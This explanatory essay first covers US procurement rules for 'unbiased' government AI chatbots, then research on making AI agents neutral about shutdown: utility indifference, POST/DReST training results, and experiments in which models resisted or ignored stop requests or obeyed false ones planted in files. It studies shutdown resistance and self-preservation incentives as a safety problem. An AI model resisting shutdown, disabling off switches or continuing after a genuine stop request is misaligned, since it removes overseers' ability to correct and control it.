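Vought sets no minimum score for models. He recognises that the principles matter more in some uses than others. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, he expects truth-seeking to be more relevant than ideological neutrality.

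Contracts must let an agency terminate if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise, but the order has no end date.

### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies can use, tried to put the principles into a standard clause. It released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the stricter wording proposed in June, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version.

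| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the system follows both principles | Ensure that it follows both | "Reasonable efforts" to make it accurate and objective |
| Ideology | No manipulation in favour of dogmas, with DEI as the example | No manipulation in favour of dogmas, with no example | No ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
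| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a percentage set in advance | Up to 25% of the affected order |

The March draft left out the order's exception for judgements that users request or can see. It also barred a chatbot from refusing requests because of its vendor's own policies. MeriTalk quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warning that this ban would make AI tools less safe by forcing them to respond "regardless of the risks". GSA removed the ban in June.

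Software companies objected most to the duty to "ensure" neutrality. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, called GSA's plan for implementing the principles infeasible. It argued that LLMs give probabilistic answers, so perfect accuracy is impossible, and asked for a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts" instead, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). The scale of government use supports this argument. If three million people each asked a chatbot one question a day and only one answer in 10,000 were slanted, it would still give 300 slanted answers daily.

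Companies that sell access to models they didn't build raised other objections. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a coalition of contractors as saying that such companies "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, a data analysis company, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA conceded much of this. The final version of the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies only when the government itself is buying AI. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a law firm's alert, reports that GSA planned to add it to its main schedule of contracts on 6 November and that formal rulemaking will follow.

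Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording with "Hallelujah". In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, she says the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. But GSA can't repeal the executive order, so agencies must still buy only models that follow the principles. Contractors must still hand over documents and testing methods related to the principles on request.

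The Pentagon has kept the original wording. On 20 October its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory and gave them three templates. One helps officials choose which disclosures to require, the second lists what bidders need to submit, and the third contains wording for the contract (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Officials can adapt all three to the risks of each purchase. A company could therefore sell the same chatbot under a GSA contract that mostly avoids the word "unbiased" and under a Pentagon contract that centers on it.

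### Four requests to a government chatbot

Suppose someone asks a government chatbot who won the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden did, though Trump and many of his supporters deny it. Truth-seeking requires the chatbot to say plainly that Biden won, and so does neutrality, because reporting the result doesn't manipulate the answer in anyone's favour. Treating the result as an open question would breach both principles, since it would misstate the evidence and help the side that disputes it.

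Other factual questions are closer to what the order calls ideology. If a user asks why the health score that predicted costs underrated Black patients' needs, an accurate answer would mention Obermeyer and colleagues' finding that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. But the order's definition of DEI includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, so officials could disagree about whether the answer is a research finding or dogma.

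A user might ask whether Congress should raise the minimum wage. Truth-seeking requires the chatbot to be accurate about the likely effects on pay and jobs, including how uncertain they are. It can't settle how to weigh higher pay for some workers against lost jobs for others. Neutrality bars the developer from secretly training the chatbot to favour one answer to that question, but the developer can choose whether the chatbot sets out several views or declines to give a view.

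If the developer did build in a view, the order's exception for visible judgements might excuse it. That exception refers to the end user, but the order's rule on compliance lets vendors disclose their judgements in technical documents, which M-26-04 has them send to agencies. An agency may have read the system prompt, while a person asking about unemployment benefits probably hasn't. Even a clear warning to users would not fully solve this, because biased chatbots can influence people who know about the bias, as Fisher and colleagues noted.

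Finally, suppose an official asks for a speech attacking the other party's tax plan. The exception applies because the user prompted the partisan judgement. The truth-seeking requirement covers requests for facts or analysis, so it doesn't require the speech to be balanced. The order doesn't settle whether an invented statistic in the speech would be a violation. A chatbot that wrote such speeches for only one party would still not be neutral, and testers could detect this with paired prompts.

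The law firm Baker Botts sees a tension between the neutrality and truthfulness requirements in the March draft. The election question shows that they conflict less than they first appear to, provided neutrality means not manipulating answers. They do conflict if officials expect neutral answers to please both parties equally. When people disagree about whether something is fact or dogma, neither principle can settle it, so the result depends on who applies the rule.

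### Public money and hidden steering

Supporters of the rule can point out that it applies to what the government buys and doesn't ban any product. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate private models, and companies can still sell slanted chatbots to anyone else. Taxpayers of every party pay for government chatbots, so they can reasonably expect those chatbots not to be slanted against their party.

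People who use government chatbots also have less choice than ordinary customers, because someone who dislikes the tax authority's chatbot can't switch to a different tax authority. A developer's well-meant choice can distort answers without users knowing, as happened with Gemini. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, reports that at the Pentagon alone, more than 3 million military and civilian personnel use the department's AI platform.

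Several critics share the goal. Hickok says the principles are great ones to aim for. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Will that it is hard to criticise testing for bias. But she objects that she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and that officials could use the phrase to reject whatever they disliked.

### Political pressure and self-assessment

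In joint comments, four civil liberties groups (CDT, EFF, PD and EPIC, 2026) described GSA's March draft as part of a wider effort to "weaponize" purchasing to influence how companies develop AI. The distinction between buying and regulating is weaker if a company trains one model for all its customers, because it may change the model for everyone to keep its government contracts.

A dispute with Anthropic partly supports this worry. 商傳媒 reports that Trump called the company radical-left and woke after it refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions, and for a time he ordered agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a security threat. Because the dispute was about military use rather than slanted answers, it shows how loosely a president can apply the word "woke", but not that officials have misused the neutrality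 rule. Anex-Ries thinks the final clause leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did, though an agency could still try to coerce a vendor.

Hickok mainly objects that the government checks too little. Under M-26-04, vendors supply the evidence about their own models, with no required level of detail, and users' complaints usually go to the vendor. Agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts only where practicable, and most of the leading developers already had contracts.

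Hickok's chief example is Grok, xAI's chatbot. A coalition that included her organisation warned OMB that Grok had produced Holocaust denial talking points and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The government continued to expand its use of Grok, although Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok is not impartial, since her organisation was party to the complaint, and the public version's failures don't prove that the government's version behaves the same way. But if officials tested that version and found it acceptable, they could answer her by publishing the results.

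Among the critics, Hickok wants more scrutiny, while McSherry and Anex-Ries fear how officials might use the power to scrutinise. Independent tests with published standards could satisfy both sides. ACT (2026), an association of app developers, asked GSA to describe its benchmarks when it signs a contract and to give companies time to correct failures. Under its June draft, GSA would have revealed the benchmarks only if the government relied on biased output to take action against a contractor.

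Hickok warns that companies can train their models to do well on known benchmarks, which is a drawback of full disclosure. An independent tester could publish the scoring rules and sample questions but keep the actual questions secret, as examiners do. The final clause instead lets the government run its own tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any "other factors" it chooses.

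## Agents trained to be neutral about being shut down

An AI agent carries out tasks that take many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. Its operator may need to stop it halfway because it is doing damage or because the task has changed. Developers therefore want the agent to be neutral about shutdown, which means it should not act to prevent or cause it. This neutrality is a safety measure, and its drawback is the work the agent leaves undone.

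### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each file it repairs, and its operator is about to stop it with 10 files left. If disabling the off switch reduced its reward by 1, the agent would still earn 9 more by disabling the switch and repairing the remaining files than by letting the operator stop it. This incentive comes from the reward for repairing files, even though nobody gave the agent the goal of staying on, and many other tasks would create the same incentive.

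Alexander Turner and colleagues generalised the point in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates their work with an agent that can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down for good. Both rooms lead to other places. Agents that maximise reward tend to avoid dead ends such as shutdown, because entering one rules out every reward available elsewhere.

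### Paying the agent for what it loses

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed "utility indifference", which compensates an agent for being shut down. Nate Soares and colleagues analysed the idea in 2015. The version in *Human Control* (2023) uses two utility functions (rules for scoring outcomes), one for the agent's normal task and one for how well it shuts down when told to.

Let N(a) be the normal score the agent expects if it takes action a and nobody presses the shutdown button. Let S(a) be the shutdown score it expects if somebody does. The developer adds a compensating term, N(a) − S(a), to the score for shutting down. If the chance of a press is p, the agent's expected score is:

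(1 − p) × N(a) + p × [S(a) + N(a) − S(a)] = N(a)

The agent's expected payoff no longer depends on the chance of a press. If N(a) is 10 and S(a) is 2, the compensation is 8, and the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore gains nothing by blocking the button or by pressing it.

To remove the agent's incentive to avoid the shutdown button, the compensation must equal the reward the agent would get by avoiding shutdown altogether. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that instead gives the agent the reward it would expect from carrying on once it has already reached the button. If carrying on from there is worth 6 but a route that avoids the button is worth 7, the agent takes the detour.

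Even the correct version has a serious weakness. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, because p has no effect on its score. It therefore has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working. If the button's cable comes loose and reattaching it would take a minute away from the task, the agent leaves it loose. It also has no reason to prepare for a stop, so it might begin rebuilding a database just before a planned shutdown.

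Soares and colleagues also wanted agents to make sure any new agents they built could be shut down. They proved that the designs they considered did not meet every requirement and concluded that the problem remained wide open, according to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019).

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the problem comes from giving the agent a complete ranking of outcomes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a theorem Thornley proved in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. An agent with a complete ranking therefore leaves the button alone only if the two options tie exactly. Utility indifference creates that tie by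 calculation, so a small error could lead the agent to prevent or cause a press.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens in one run, up to shutdown. A POST agent prefers a long run with 3 coins to an equally long run with 2, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. "Prefer" describes only behaviour here, so an agent prefers one option if it would always choose it over the other, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

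Someone can lack a preference between two options because they are indifferent or because they have what decision theorists call a preferential gap. A small improvement to one option shows the difference. Someone who is indifferent between two identical banknotes will take the left one if you add a penny to it. Someone with a preferential gap between a career in law and one in music will probably still be undecided if the law firm adds a penny to the salary.

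Suppose an agent chooses at random between a short run with 1 coin and a long run with 1 coin. If we add a coin to the long run, an indifferent agent will always choose the long run. A POST agent will still choose at random, even though it always chooses a long run with 2 coins over a long run with 1. No single scale can represent these choices, because the short run would need the same value as two long runs that differ in value. The POST agent's preferences are therefore incomplete. Phillips-Brown similarly thinks some web pages are incomparable in relevance.

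### The coin experiment

Thornley and colleagues tested whether training could produce this pattern in simple agents that move around a small grid. In their main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The most valuable coin the agent can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run.

Ordinary agents received a reward equal to the value of each coin. The others trained on "discounted reward for same-length trajectories" (DReST), which groups runs in the same grid into a series. In run number i, the reward for a coin of value c is:

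λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here n is the number of earlier runs in the series of the same length as this one, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and the researchers set it at 0.9.

Dividing by m makes a perfect short run count as much as a perfect long one. The other factor reduces the reward for repeating a length. If the first ten runs were all long, a perfect eleventh run earns 0.9⁵ = 0.59 if it is long and 0.9⁻⁵ = 1.69 if it is short. Alternating would earn a high reward, but the agent can't tell from its observations which run it is in, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues prove this for every series of more than one run.

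They measure neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l), summed over the lengths l

P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often, 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those it could have collected in a run of the length it chose.

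Later experiments used larger systems. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids not used in training. For an updated version on the forum LessWrong, the team trained two language models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on new kinds of task.

| Agent | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
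|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, training grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Neural network (PPO), new grids | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Neural network (A2C), new grids | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, new tasks | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new tasks | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

DReST made every agent much more neutral except Llama, which was already fairly neutral. The neural networks also became more useful on new grids, although they were less useful than ordinary networks on the grids they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random stopped the networks from relying on quirks of the training grids. But the higher usefulness scores don't mean these networks collected more coins overall, because the measure doesn't count the coins they could have collected by choosing a different length.

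### What random choice costs

Suppose the best short run yields 1 coin and the best long run yields 3. An agent that always chooses the long run earns 3 coins, while an agent that chooses each half the time earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 on average, a third less. Both agents still score 1 for usefulness.

Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax" and notes that the loss in coins has no upper limit. If the long run yielded 99 coins, an agent that chose evenly between the two lengths would lose 49. With two lengths, the agent can't lose more than half of what it could have earned, since it still takes the better run half the time. If there were ten lengths and only one was valuable, it could lose nearly 90%.

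Thornley and colleagues deliberately left total coins out of their measure because rewarding the total would teach agents to prefer long runs. They expect a much smaller loss in real use, where an agent can't choose exactly how long it runs. Whatever it does, its operator might stop it in a minute or let it run all day, so its actions only change how likely each length is.

They compare this to an ice cream shop that gives away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference among lengths shouldn't use resources to change the odds of shutdown. Thornley derives a rule he calls Neutrality+ from POST and some further conditions. Roughly, the agent does its task as well as it can while treating the odds of each length as fixed.

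For example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the operator will stop the agent early. If the agent gets 1 coin from a short run and 3 from a long one, its expected total is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 3 = 2.9 coins. Now suppose it could pay 0.05 coins to block the off switch and be almost certain of a long run. An ordinary agent would pay, because that raises its expected total to about 2.95 coins. A neutral agent would not, because paying leaves it with 0.05 coins less whether the run is short or long. Neutrality now costs 0.05 coins instead of 1.

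This also explains why the agent shouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Resisting takes time or computing power that it could use for the task, so for any given length of time it runs, it does better by allowing shutdown.

One drawback of the rule is that a neutral agent wouldn't spend 0.05 coins to prevent a power cut from ending its run early, even if everyone wanted it to continue. It also wouldn't spend coins to repair a broken shutdown button, so the proposal only partly fixes the weakness of utility indifference. The proposal does give the agent a reason to prepare for early shutdown, because the agent still prefers better short runs to worse ones. Cullen and colleagues have not yet measured how much useful work such agents do in total.

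### A test with uncertain shutdown

The updated study tested whether language models trained on POST would refuse to give up score for better odds of a longer run. In each of 500 questions, the model could leave the odds of shutdown alone or shift them towards a longer run. Shifting them raised the expected score overall but lowered the score for each possible run length.

Longer runs score more, so an agent can raise its expected score by giving up points to make a long run more likely. Suppose a short run scores 4, a long run scores 10, and the chance of a long run is 20%. The expected score is 5.2. If the agent can raise that chance to 80% by giving up one point at either length, the expected score becomes 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8. An agent that maximises its expected score would give up the point, but a neutral agent would not.

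DReST training cut the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of questions where paying was the most likely answer fell from more than half for both models to 1% for Qwen and zero for Llama. An agent that followed the rule perfectly would never pay, so the theory predicts the direction of the change better than its size. Llama also became less likely to change the odds when doing so would have improved its score at every length, which suggests it had partly learned to avoid any option that changes the odds.

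In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model could reduce a human overseer's control to run for longer. It did so 91% of the time before DReST training and 47% afterwards. Choosing randomly between the two options would give a similar result to 47%, so this is weaker evidence that the model had learned not to interfere with shutdown.

### Exploiting or completing the preferences

Critics of incomplete preferences argue that others can exploit an agent that has them. Suppose an agent has a long run worth 2 coins and someone offers to swap it for a short run worth 1. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It may then swap the short run for a long run worth 1 coin for the same reason. The agent now has a long run worth 1 coin, although it prefers the long run worth 2 that it started with.

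John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into bad strategies like this. Sami Petersen argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that agents can avoid these strategies by considering the whole sequence of swaps and rejecting any plan that ends in something worse than another plan offers. In the example, the agent could keep the original run or stop after the first swap, but it would not make both swaps.

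This protection creates a new problem because an agent that accepts the short run must then refuse the long run worth 1, just as if it preferred the short one. Over many choices, it might act as if it had a complete ranking of short and long runs. Petersen calls this "trammelling", and *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* discusses the worry. For example, an agent might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button and then stop its operators from pressing it.

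Thornley's answer to both objections is resolute choice, in which an agent settles on a plan and keeps to it. I don't think this is enough, since the plan might include guarding the off switch. The proposal also needs the argument that guarding the switch uses resources, which implies that the plan would go better without it, however long the agent runs before shutdown.

That argument fails whenever resisting shutdown has no downside for the agent or benefits it. Thornley and colleagues think this is rare, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* suggests that an agent might gain slightly from dismantling the shutdown button and using its parts for something else. The agent would then do better by removing the button, however long it ran before shutdown, and neutrality would give it no reason to leave the button alone.

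An agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. In the LessWrong discussion of the updated study, a defender of the proposal concedes that POST doesn't rule this out, but argues that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral. The defender adds that a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was building, so people would probably notice.

### Whether the training would last

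Thornley intends POST as a backstop in case an agent learns the wrong goals. It would be a poor backstop if teaching an agent POST were as hard as teaching it the right goals. Thornley thinks POST should be easier to teach, because the rule is simple and a developer can observe the length of a run exactly. Judging whether a complicated action served people's interests is much harder.

The method also tolerates some error in the reward calculation. Developers of real agents may not know m, the most that a run of each length could yield, so Thornley and colleagues trained agents without dividing by m. One run length offered a coin worth 1, and the other offered a coin whose value they varied. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. But these were simple agents on a grid, and the language models only answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers have not yet tested the method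 on agents doing long tasks with real tools.

### Whether current agents need it

Thorstad doubts that shutdown resistance is common enough to justify the drawbacks of training agents to be neutral about shutdown, because an agent that gives some weight to human wishes or safety would treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that carrying on could do harm. Thorstad also thinks the experiments are weaker evidence of resistance than they seem. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated resistance in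 the three models they tested.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, tested newer models in more realistic settings. The researchers inserted requests to stop into recordings of coding work and gave each model a way to check the sender's digital signature. In 63,000 tests, models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the collection of tasks. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and hid false requests, which the models were supposed to ignore, in files that the models read. The table shows the results for one collection, Terminal-Bench 2.

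| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a false request, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

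Many of these failures have little to do with a preference for longer runs. When models with the signature check failed to stop on Terminal-Bench, the reason they gave most often was that the request looked suspicious (39%). Neutrality training wouldn't help a model tell a real request from a false one, whereas the signature check sharply reduced failures for most models.

But in 22% of the failures, the model wrote that the task came first. In 11% of the failures on Terminal-Bench and 61% of those in recordings of real developers' sessions, the model continued even after confirming that the request was genuine. A better signature check can't fix those cases, but training a model not to favour longer runs might.
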